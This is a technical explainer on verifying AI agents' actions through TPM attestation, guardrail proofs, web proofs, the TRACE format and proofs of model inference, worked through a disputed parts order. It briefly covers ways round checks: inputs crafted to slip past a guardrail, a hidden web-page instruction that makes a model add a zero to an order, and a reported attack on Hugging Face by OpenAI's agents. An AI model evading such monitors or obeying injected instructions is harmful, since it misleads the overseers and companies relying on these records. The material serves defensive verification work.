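A program that requests a quote from a TPM can supply a short piece of data, which the TPM signs together with the register values. Sokolov uses this data to link the quote to the action:

quote data = H(hash of outcome ‖ nonce).

Sokolov acknowledges that the method is not new. Intel's SGX has a field for the same purpose, and the existing system Keylime continuously checks TPM quotes from servers.

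With the toy hash function, the parts order could go like this:

1. The supplier sends the nonce 58.
2. The buyer's gateway places the order for 4,000 parts and writes a record with the hash 06.
3. The gateway calculates 0658 → 76 and asks the TPM for a quote containing 76.
4. The TPM signs 76 together with its register values.
5. The supplier repeats the calculation, and the Verifier compares the registers with the Reference Values.

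If the buyer later presents the altered record for 400 parts, with the hash 67, the calculation gives 6758 → 65, which does not match the 76 in the quote. But the buyer still knows the nonce and could use its TPM to generate a new quote containing 65. The supplier should therefore keep the original quote, or register it in a transparency log on the day of the order.

The quote shows only that some program on the machine submitted the number 76 while the registers had those values, not that the record is true. The supplier has good reason to believe the record if the registers cover every program that can request a quote and the approved gateway records orders correctly.

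*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, warns that a reference from the record to the quote, without one from the quote to the record, does not expose a forged outcome. The buyer could sign a new record for 400 parts and refer to the same genuine quote.

The draft proposes separate hashes in the record for the mandate, the action, the outcome and the platform Evidence, so an investigator can tell which of them someone has replaced. The record and the quote cannot each contain a hash of the entire other, because each would have to be finished before the other. Instead, the gateway can first get a quote for the outcome and then include the quote's hash in the finished record.

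### One quote per record or one per key

The gateway could instead create a signing key inside its protected environment and attest the key once:

quote data = H(public key ‖ nonce).

After that, it signs records in the ordinary way. Anyone with the quote can see which software held the key when the TPM signed the quote.

The time needed to produce and verify a quote depends on the hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attestation on Amazon's cloud took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to verify. At those speeds, separate quotes for 10,000 records would take about 16 minutes to produce and about 50 seconds to verify.

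| | One quote per record | One quote per signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Work for 10,000 records | 10,000 quotes | One quote and 10,000 ordinary signatures |
| What it proves about the machine | Its measured state when it quoted this record | Its measured state when it attested the key |
| A later change to the software | Shows in the next quote, if something measures it | Stays hidden until the gateway attests again |
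| A thief with the record-signing key | Still needs a quote from an approved machine | Can sign false records until somebody revokes the key |

A key attested at 10:00:00 would still work at 10:04:00 despite the new tool, as would a secret released after an appraisal. This is part of a wider problem. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established but continuous attestation of running systems as "largely undefined".

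The gateway can narrow the gap by deleting its key whenever the configuration changes and attesting a new one. A TPM can also restrict a key so that it works only while certain registers have particular values. Neither measure helps if an attacker exploits a flaw in the running gateway without changing anything the machine measures, and a quote for every record would not help either.

A compromise is to quote the latest hash in the record chain, which depends on all the earlier records. With one quote for every 100 records, 10,000 records need 100 quotes, which take about 10 seconds. Each quote fixes the contents of 100 records but shows the machine's state only at the end of the batch. For the buyer's gateway, it seems sensible to attest the key at start-up and after every change, and to add a separate quote for any order above 5,000 euros, since this delays the order by only about a tenth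 of a second.

### An experiment with an emulated TPM

Sokolov tested the link between outcome and quote on one workstation, using the program swtpm to imitate a TPM. A simulated start-up added measurements to four registers. The register meant to identify the model contained a made-up value instead of the hash of real model weights. Sokolov then wrote an artificial action record, combined the outcome's hash with a fresh nonce, and requested a quote.

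A small program took the place of the Verifier. It checked the signature and the quote data, then compared the registers with values recorded earlier in a good state.

| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | The value standing for the model | Contested |
| C | The nonce, while reusing the quote from case A | Expired |
| Forged outcome | The outcome, while reusing the quote from case A | Rejected |

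All four cases turned out as intended. Case B matters most for the supplier, because swapping the model would leave the signature valid and the action record unchanged.

Sokolov lists five caveats:

1. The TPM was software, so the experiment shows that the protocol works but not that hardware protects it.
2. The substitute Verifier did not check Endorsements, read Reference Values in the CoRIM format or issue results in the AR4SI and EAR formats.
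3. The action record was artificial and did not come from a working agent.
4. The match between these verdicts and the results of a real Verifier is provisional.
5. Each verdict had only one test. Case C did not cover an expired result or a lapsed Endorsement, and case B did not measure a real model.

Another difficulty with telling the verdicts apart is that the nonce and the outcome go into the same hash, so a stale nonce and a forged outcome both produce a mismatch. If the supplier in the toy example sent a new nonce, 31, it would expect 0631 → 49 but find the old 76. With a forged outcome, it would expect 65 and also find 76. To learn which happened, the Verifier would have to repeat the calculation with the nonces it sent earlier.

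The August draft reports a later run with Project Veraison's Verifier in place of the substitute, again with an emulated TPM. Veraison returned an affirming result for the good state and a contraindicated one when the outcome was different, and again when Sokolov altered one byte of the signed data. The run partly addresses the second and fourth caveats.

However, in this run Sokolov put the outcome's hash in a register instead of the quote data, so the expected register values depended on the outcome. A Verifier using this method would need new Reference Values for every order and would have to know the right quantity before it could check it. The original formula avoids this problem because it puts the hash in the quote data.

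The run also showed that Veraison's standard code for TPMs checked the signature and the registers but did not compare the nonce in the quote with the one sent. Sokolov did not try an old quote, but concludes that one could still receive an affirming result. To fix this, the code should pass the nonce to the appraisal policy, which should reject a mismatch. Sokolov notes that this was community-maintained reference code, not a production service. Still, before relying on its Verifier, a supplier should test that it rejects an old quote.

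### Authorisation and platform state

A reviewer has to judge both the action and the machine, so Sokolov proposes a two-part verdict. One part is based on the action record and the permissions policy, and the other on the appraisal of the hardware Evidence.

| Part | Verdict | Example in the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Authorised | The order costs 40,000 euros and the mandate allows 50,000 |
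| Authorisation | Unauthorised | The mandate allows only 5,000 euros |
| Authorisation | Indeterminate | The record does not identify a mandate |
| Platform | Attested | A fresh quote matches the Reference Values |
| Platform | Contested | A fresh quote includes the tool enabled at 10:02:00, which nobody has approved |
| Platform | Expired | The quote contains an old nonce |

The two parts give nine possible pairs. The experiment covered only three, because its artificial record was always authorised. Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting failure, since the record looks correct but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed.

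Keeping the two parts separate prevents good evidence about one from hiding a problem with the other. The August draft also separates them in the software, so the Verifier reports on the platform and the supplier uses its own policy to decide on authorisation.

The three platform verdicts don't cover AR4SI's "none" tier, which Sokolov says means an inconclusive appraisal. "Contested" also combines warnings with failures, so an unreviewed tool and a replaced operating system would get the same label, even though the supplier would want to treat them differently.

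Neither part settles the dispute over quantity, because both orders are within the mandate and the same machine in the same state could have produced either. The hash of the outcome distinguishes them, as long as someone kept the text of the order.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks those that break a rule. Users of somebody else's agent normally can't tell whether it has one. Jin and colleagues built a system that attests the guardrail and ties each attestation to a particular reply.

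OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE. The measured image contains a small Linux system, the guardrail, a proxy and a program that requests attestations. The agent can reach a language model only through the proxy, so the guardrail can inspect everything that passes between them. The developer's own prompt and settings load afterwards and are not measured, so the developer can keep them secret.

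For each exchange, the enclave can produce an attestation containing Hash(input, reply). A user compares the measurement with the published guardrail code, then checks that the hash matches the conversation. But in the team's demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the hash covered only the reply, so a reply such as "yes, confirmed" could pass as the answer to a different question. A version for orders should therefore include the input in the hash.

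The team simulated three kinds of tampering. Users' checks detected altered guardrail code in all 10 trials, an altered byte of the attestation in all 100, and an altered reply in all 100. The results confirm that the software works as designed, but the team did not test an attack on the enclave itself.

The main language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave. So did Llama Guard 3, which one guardrail used to classify text as safe or unsafe. The attestation therefore covers the code that called Llama Guard 3, but users still have to trust the company that ran that model. Another guardrail, Loki, checked factual claims by searching the web.

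| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Reply in the same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Reply in the same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Including a tenth of a second for the attestation, the whole exchange took 41% longer in the Llama Guard test and 28% longer in the Loki test. These figures agree with the team's average of 34%, but they are rough because individual times varied widely.

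The enclave needed a machine that cost 0.192 dollars an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary one at 0.0104 dollars. Over a 30-day month the difference is about 131 dollars, which is small for a company placing 40,000-euro orders.

Jin and colleagues warn that users should not treat proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and in the team's tests Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can study the published code and look for inputs that get past it. The unmeasured part of the agent could also exploit a flaw in the measured part, for instance by running its own commands inside the enclave. The team suggests limiting the part the developer keeps private to text that cannot run as a program.

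For the parts order, the guardrail could be the 500-part cap, which is harder to fool than a text classifier. The supplier could verify that the guardrail had run on this order, which it could not do with an ordinary signed record from the buyer. The supplier would have to trust Amazon, whose key certifies the attestation, but the buyer would not control the hardware.

### VET: evidence about web connections

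Many agents do little computation of their own and mostly call web services. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest host that can swap an agent's model, change its inputs or write its replies. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), each agent has an Agent Identity Document that lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. The document's hash is the agent's identity, so the host can't substitute another model without changing that identity. For each result, the host supplies proofs that the listed services produced the steps leading to it.

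For an online service, the host can use a Web Proof, in which it makes the TLS connection jointly with a third party called a notary. Each has only part of the secret keys, so neither can complete the connection alone. The notary never sees the readable text, but at the end it signs a commitment to the conversation. The host can then reveal selected parts while hiding passwords and private prompts. The web service does not need to change.

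A TEE proxy is faster than a Web Proof. The host sends its request through a program in protected hardware, which forwards it and attests to the request and the reply. But the proxy sees the unencrypted text, so someone who breaks into the hardware could read the host's passwords. Grigor and colleagues recommend proxies for public data and Web Proofs for secrets.

The test application, VeriTrade, combines the two. It fetches cryptocurrency prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a TEE proxy, then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a trading decision. It uses a Web Proof for the answer and trades on the exchange CoW Swap. Anyone can check the proofs that accompany a trade. Over 20 runs of each method, a decision took an average of 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof for the model and 4.2 seconds with a proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds matter little to an agent that trades occasionally,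 but would rule out fast trading.

The team also timed single calls to five models, with requests of 500 bytes and replies of about 1 kilobyte. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
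| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Web Proofs slow down as a conversation grows, because each request repeats the earlier messages. Grigor and colleagues say they typically take less than three times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd message, four of the five models exceed this, and Mistral 3B takes almost eight times as long. The comparison slightly overstates the slowdown, since the direct times come from a single short message. Summarising old messages would keep the requests shorter.

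The notary also limits how much data a connection can carry. A single long connection ran out of capacity after six messages, so the team opens a new connection for each message and prepares the next connection while the model is still answering. This allowed 32 messages in a session.

VET replaces trust in the host with trust in the notary and the web services. Someone with the notary's signing key could forge proofs. Running the notary in an Intel TDX machine adds some protection, though physical attacks on TDX would still be a concern. It also raised the time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds. VET's threat model excludes the model provider, so a Web Proof shows what the provider's server sent but not which model produced it.

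For the disputed order, a Web Proof could show that the provider's server replied with an instruction to order 4,000 parts. This would rule out the tool enabled at 10:02:00 as the source of that number, unless the tool had already influenced the prompt. Without it, an investigator would have to rely on the buyer's log.

A dishonest buyer could still rerun the model and show only the result it wants. If the model answers "400" once in ten attempts, the buyer needs ten calls on average to get a genuine proof of that answer. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can withhold results and that their scheme does not guarantee freshness. The buyer should therefore have to send the proof with the order, before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

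### TRACE

The systems above each use their own format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common one. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing products, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. OPAQUE introduced TRACE in June 2026 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August.

According to the software's package page, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a Trust Record is a single signed file, tied to hardware attestation, that covers the agent's policy, the hardware environment, the class of data the agent handled and the tools it called. The sample record has a field called cnf, which in tokens of this kind normally identifies a key that the holder must prove it has. If the buyer's gateway signed its action records with that key, the Trust Record could serve as the one-time attestation of the key. The sample's time of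 issue is 23 June 2025, a year before the launch, presumably by mistake.

TRACE reuses existing standards where it can. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) explains TRACE's use of EAT, RATS and SCITT, and OPAQUE (2026) names the other three standards.

| Standard | Purpose in TRACE |
|---|---|
| EAT | Container for the claims |
| RATS | Roles of Attester, Verifier and Relying Party |
| SCITT | Registration in a transparency log |
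| SPIFFE | Identity of the running program |
| SLSA | Origin of the software |
| EAR | Attestation Results |

This makes TRACE easier to adopt for companies that already use some of these standards, but TRACE depends on their unfinished parts. EAR, for example, is still a draft.

A first implementation is available as a Python library. According to its package page, it is a developer preview and may have incompatible changes before version 1.0. OPAQUE reports more than 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure does not measure how many companies use it.

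Most of the larger claims also come from OPAQUE. Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, overstates what TRACE can do when he says it lets companies prove what their agents "actually did", because attested software can still record an action incorrectly. OPAQUE also cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that written policies do not prove which controls remained in force. That is fair, but a record of the controls would not have stopped the agents. Neither OPAQUE's announcement nor the Linux Foundation's reports delay measurements, attack tests or results from an outside evaluation.

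The project's lead, Imran Siddique, created the Agent Governance Toolkit. TRACE would provide the hardware evidence that the toolkit's handshake lacks.

It was unclear at first who would run the project. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, would host the technical work, and Help Net Security repeated this in *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements. A Japanese report from late September, ITmedia's *AIエージェントの監査証拠を標準化 特定クラウドに依存しないオープン仕様「TRACE」* (2026), names only the Linux Foundation as the project's host.

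A Trust Record for the parts order could show that the buyer's agent ran under a particular spending policy and called the ordering tool. The published descriptions cover the tools an agent calls but not the details of each call, so the quantity ordered would probably have to come from a separate action record. The two companies would need to link that record to the Trust Record when the buyer placed the order.

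## Checking that the model produced the output

Suppose the buyer can show the full prompt its agent sent to the model and a reply telling the agent to order 400 parts. The supplier suspects that somebody wrote the reply afterwards or that a cheaper model produced it. A hash of the weights would show which model the machine had loaded, and a TEE could attest to the computation if its hardware were sound. Without either, the obvious test is to give the same prompt to the same model and compare the replies.

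### Why a second run may give a different reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. The random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. Sokolov points out that recording the seed is enough to reproduce these choices only if the random number generator restarts from it under a fixed algorithm. Otherwise the record must also include the generator's internal state when the reply began.

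At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the highest score, yet replies still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way computers add. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to register next to 10²⁰. If this sum were one token's score and another token scored 0.05, the order of addition would decide which token the model chose. Real differences are much smaller, so they change the choice only when two tokens' scores are almost equal.

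A model's replies to the same prompt vary mainly because of batching, according to Thinking Machines. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The buyer can't control how many other customers are using the server at the time. The number and type of GPUs also affect replies, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Many engineers blame the GPU's parallel cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines disagrees because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results.

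In two small Llama models, batch size changed between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens, as *MarginGate* (2026) reports. At 0.5%, and if the changes are independent, a reply of 200 tokens has a

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one change, and the text after it may be completely different. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies.

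Software can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A checker with the same software and the same type of GPU could then require an identical reply. Two companies' software and GPUs will rarely match that closely, so they need a method that tolerates small differences.

### Re-running with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues propose a method called Token-DiFR:

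1. The provider and the checker agree on the model, the sampling settings and a seed.
2. For each token, the provider's software uses the seed to generate a random number for every candidate. It multiplies these numbers by the temperature, adds them to the model's scores and picks the highest total.
3. The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores at every position, so this is much faster than writing the reply again.
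4. The checker adds the same random numbers. At each position, it subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total, which gives 0 if the two agree.
5. It averages these differences and rejects the reply if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

For the parts order, suppose the checker's total is 9.0 for "400" and 8.9 for "4,000". If the recorded reply is "4,000", rounding might explain it, because the totals differ by only 0.1. If the total for "4,000" were 3.0, rounding could hardly explain that reply.

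In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method reliably detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits. With the largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. An order may contain only a few dozen tokens, which is probably too few to reveal a compressed model, though a large difference in the tokens that state the quantity would still stand out.

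Re-running a whole agent is harder because its tools may return different answers the second time. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) proposes recording each tool's answer and feeding it back during the re-run. This can show that the later steps fit the recorded answer, but not that the tool gave it. The paper also compares outputs by meaning where exact matches are impossible, and uses the median of several runs because one run isn't enough to distinguish a false record from ordinary variation. The quantity in an order should still have to match exactly, since a measure of meaning might treat "order 400 parts" and "order 4,000 parts" as nearly the same.

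### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider save a small trace of the computation while it writes the reply:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider's software takes the internal values of the model's last layer and selects the 128 largest, with their positions. Rounding affects large values least.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes.
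3. The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and recomputes the values.
4. It accepts the reply if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude) and the others differ only slightly in their digits.

The threshold of 38 mismatches leaves a comfortable margin in these tests. Honest runs with different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 and a different model at least 125. But Ong and colleagues found only a small margin for 8-bit compression, and they expect slight changes to the prompt or weights to be much harder to detect.

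Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens.

Neither fingerprint shows that the model generated the text. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, a provider could write any text, run it through the right model and get perfect fingerprints. They argue that the main incentive to cheat is gone, because the provider still has to pay to run the right model. That argument is weaker here, because a buyer trying to escape a bill for 40,000 euros could easily afford to run the approved model on a forged reply of "order 400 parts". The supplier should therefore give little weight to fingerprints that the buyer produces only after the dispute begins.

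### Proving the computation

Both methods require the checker to have the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them to check most commercial models. A cryptographic proof removes this requirement. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produce the reply. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

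These proofs are possible because testing a calculation at a random point takes much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes a way to test such a product. Suppose the provider multiplies the column (2, 3) by the row (4, 5) and reports 8, 10, 12 and 15. The test is whether

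8 + 10z + 12z² + 15z³ = (2 + 3z²)(4 + 5z)

for a random number z. With z = 10, both sides equal 16,308. If the provider had reported 14 instead of 15, the left side would be 15,308. A wrong answer can pass for at most three values of z, and real systems choose z from an enormous range. The provider proves that the test succeeds for the committed weights, so the checker never has to see them.

Earlier systems were too slow for everyday use. In 2024, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a computation by a 13-billion-parameter model and another 803 seconds for a second step. Ong and colleagues describe that step as checking, while Karvonen and colleagues describe it as proving. It was probably proving, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a computation by a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds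 to check it. Wang claims to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed only separate parts of it. One multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days.

FlashProve, which Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, is far faster than VerInf, an earlier system. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU with Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. A request of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about 9 seconds of GPU time. VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The provider also spends 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests.

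FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and covers only a version of the model that uses whole numbers and no random sampling. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched that version's first choice at every position. To pass this strict test, a provider therefore has to use the whole-number version from the start. FlashProve also has a looser test for stored replies, which accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice, but passing it proves less. Ticong also notes that the main benchmark checked only one token per request, although Anthropic measured no slowdown when it checked every token of a reply.

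The proof in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers every token of the reply, the random sampling and the point at which the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable uses whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model's top-ranked token at almost 14% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, however, scores on two standard tests stayed within 1.7 points of the originals.

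Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that FlashProve accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. If a reply placing an order ended with "4000" and each digit were a token, removing the last token would change the order to 400.

Other researchers reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in randomly chosen layers of a model, but reports only one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove whole replies from commercial services, although some of its security figures depend on provisional assumptions.

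| | Re-run with a tolerance | Fingerprints | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Token-DiFR | TOPLOC | FlashProve |
| What to store | Prompt, reply, settings and seed | Prompt, reply and 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Prompt, reply and 18.78 MB per 1,024-token request |
| What the checker holds | The weights | The weights | A 6.5 MB commitment |
| Largest model tested | 30 billion parameters | 70 billion | 400 billion |
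| Extra work for the provider | None | 0.26 ms per token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use |
| Work for the checker | One pass through the model | 81 ms | 17 s on 24 processor threads |
| What it detects | Compressed models, wrong seeds | Different models, added prompts | Any model other than the committed one, for the tokens it checks |
| What it misses | Some small changes of temperature | Text from another source that somebody ran through the right model | Early cut-offs; it does not cover random sampling |

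TOPLOC's times are for a 13-billion-parameter model. For a model with public weights, re-running with a known seed seems the best choice, because it requires no extra work from the provider and tests how the software chose the words. If the weights are secret, an outsider needs a proof. According to Ticong, no commercial Anthropic service offers one yet.

### Checking a random sample

Checking every call may take too much computation, but checking some at random can reveal a provider that cheats regularly. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that ran on strangers' computers and used TOPLOC to check their outputs up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced them. The strangers did not know which outputs the project would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

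Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model in 2% of calls and an auditor checks 100 random calls perfectly. Each call has a 98% chance of being genuine, so the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The auditor would need to check 149 calls for a 95% chance of catching the provider cheating, and 228 for a 99% chance. If the provider cheated in only 0.1% of calls, checking 100 calls would catch it less than 10% of the time.

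In practice, checks also reject some genuine calls. If a check rejects 1% of them, an audit of 100 genuine calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so the auditor should investigate a rejected call before accusing anyone.

The selection must also be unpredictable. Karvonen and colleagues warn that if an auditor checks only requests at temperature zero, the provider can run the right model for those and a cheaper one for everything else.

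### What this means for the disputed order

A clean audit provides little evidence about any single order. If all 100 audited calls pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider substitutes the model in less than 3% of calls. But the disputed call may be one of the exceptions, especially if somebody interfered only with large orders. If the buyer made 10,000 calls that month, there is a 1% chance that the audit included the disputed one.

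The companies need to check that call itself, which they can do only if somebody kept the prompt, settings, seed and reply. Storing these for every order above 5,000 euros would cost very little. The buyer should also register hashes of these records in a transparency log on the day of the order.

The buyer should not choose the seed, because it could try different seeds until the model wrote "400". Sable derives the seed from a nonce that the client supplies, and here the seed could be derived from the supplier's nonce. The buyer would have to register the prompt's hash before receiving the nonce. Otherwise, it could reword the prompt until it got the answer it wanted.

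If the check shows that the approved model's output was 400 but the supplier received a signed order for 4,000, something changed the number after the model produced it, perhaps the tool enabled at 10:02:00.

All three methods check whether the model produced the reply, not whether the buyer authorised the order or whether the order made sense. If the genuine reply was 4,000, they would accept it even if the model had read a web page with a hidden instruction to add a zero. They would also accept it if the buyer's mandate allowed only 5,000 euros or its factory needed only 400 parts.

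## Reviewing an action when the records fall short

Checking the model's reply covers only one step between the buyer's need for parts and the supplier's delivery. To settle the dispute, somebody has to compare the two companies' records with each other and with those of outsiders such as the bank. Some facts will not be in any of these records.

### The disputed order, step by step

Suppose the companies appoint an independent reviewer three weeks after the order. The reviewer asks each company for its records before it has seen the other's, so that neither can adjust its story, and receives the following:

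| Record | Supplied by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Signed order | Supplier | 4,000 parts, signed with the buyer's order key |
| Action record with a log receipt | Buyer | 400 parts, signed by the buyer's gateway and registered at 10:04 |
| Evidence, Reference Values and policy | Verifier | State of the buyer's agent between 10:00:00 and 10:00:02 |
| Mandate | Buyer | Orders up to 50,000 euros |
| Payment | Bank | 4,000 euros on the day of the order |
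| Weight of the shipment | Carrier | 200 kilograms |

This shows which records each company can produce, but either company may have left out a record that would hurt its case.

The reviewer then checks the signatures and log receipts. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes a procedure that works offline. For each record, the reviewer's software confirms that the required fields are present, rebuilds the signed text, verifies the signature and checks the link to the previous record. It also compares the signing key with one that the reviewer obtained independently. Without this comparison, the buyer could present a consistent chain signed with a newly created key. The software must also report a damaged or unsigned entry as a failure, because skipping it could hide tampering.

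Both the order for 4,000 parts and the record for 400 pass. The reviewer knows which key signed each text and that the buyer's record existed when the log accepted it. The signatures do not show which number the buyer wanted or whether somebody had stolen a key. They do narrow the search, because the two keys belong to different programs. The gateway signed the record, and the tool enabled at 10:02:00, which converts approved orders into the supplier's format and sends them, used the order key.

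The reviewer checks the Evidence by repeating the appraisal with the Reference Values and policy from that day. The result is again affirming, which establishes the agent's state at the start of the exchange. For 10:04:00, the reviewer has only the buyer's own configuration log, which lists the new tool but has no hardware signature.

The mandate covers orders for both 400 and 4,000 parts. But *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026), a draft written for reviews that take place months later and across companies, requires the executed action to be the same as the approved one, so the gateway's approval of 400 parts does not authorise an order for 4,000. Schrock also warns that the absence of a revocation notice does not prove that an authority was still in force, so the reviewer needs a dated status record for the mandate. This step establishes that the agent had the power to order 4,000 parts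 but the buyer's controls approved only 400. The contract and the courts determine which of the two binds the buyer.

The buyer says that 4,000 euros was the full price of 400 parts, while the supplier says it was a 10% deposit on 4,000 parts. The bank's record is consistent with both claims. The carrier's record is more useful. If each part weighs 50 grams, the recorded weight of 200 kilograms means the supplier shipped 4,000 parts, since 400 would weigh only 20 kilograms. However, suppliers sometimes ship the wrong quantity, so the weight doesn't prove what the buyer ordered.

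The best remaining test is to run the tool again. If the buyer kept the version from that day, the reviewer can give it the gateway's order for 400 and check the output. If the tool treats 400 as the number of packs of ten and writes 4,000, the reviewer has a likely cause, although the companies still have to agree on who bears the loss.

### Actions that nobody recorded

The reviewer was lucky that the buyer's gateway had recorded the order, because a hash chain cannot reveal an action that was never recorded.

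The best technical answer is still a gateway that holds the only credentials for placing orders, but Schrock notes that whether anyone can bypass it depends on how the company sets up its systems, not on the record format. Orders could bypass the gateway through an administrator, a second interface, a credential left in an old program or a separate payment route. The reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every credential that could have placed an order, and test whether the old ones still work.

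Countersignatures from the other company provide a separate check. Suppose the supplier holds 12 signed orders from the buyer for that month, but the gateway recorded only 11. Either one order bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to record it. This comparison seems more reliable than inspecting the gateway, because the supplier has its own reasons to keep every order. But it covers only dealings with this supplier. If the agent also deleted a file on the buyer's network, no other company would have a record of it.

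### Inputs that may be false

A complete record can still contain false information. Suppose the buyer's agent placed its order because the stock system reported an empty shelf. A signed record can show that the report arrived and that the agent read it, but not that the shelf was empty.

*Trust infrastructure for AI agents* presents the plans of the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new research centre with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The paper's main example resembles the parts order. A manufacturer's agent is looking for a component, and a supplier's agent makes claims about its production, carbon footprint and finances. The manufacturer cannot check these claims because the records behind them are confidential.

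CCTI wants to develop two kinds of technology for this. Attestation would tie each piece of data to its source, such as a measuring device or an accounting system. Cryptographic proofs would then combine the data into evidence for a claim without disclosing the data. In the parts order, the supplier might prove that it has at least 4,000 parts in stock without revealing how many more it has or who else has ordered some.

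The centre announced its launch on 9 November 2026, so these are aims, not results. Its hypothesis is that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise could not. Cryptography alone seems unlikely to remove a buyer's need to trust whoever installed and inspected a measuring device. If a warehouse scale signs its readings, the signature shows that this scale reported 200 kilograms, but somebody could have put a box of scrap metal on it.

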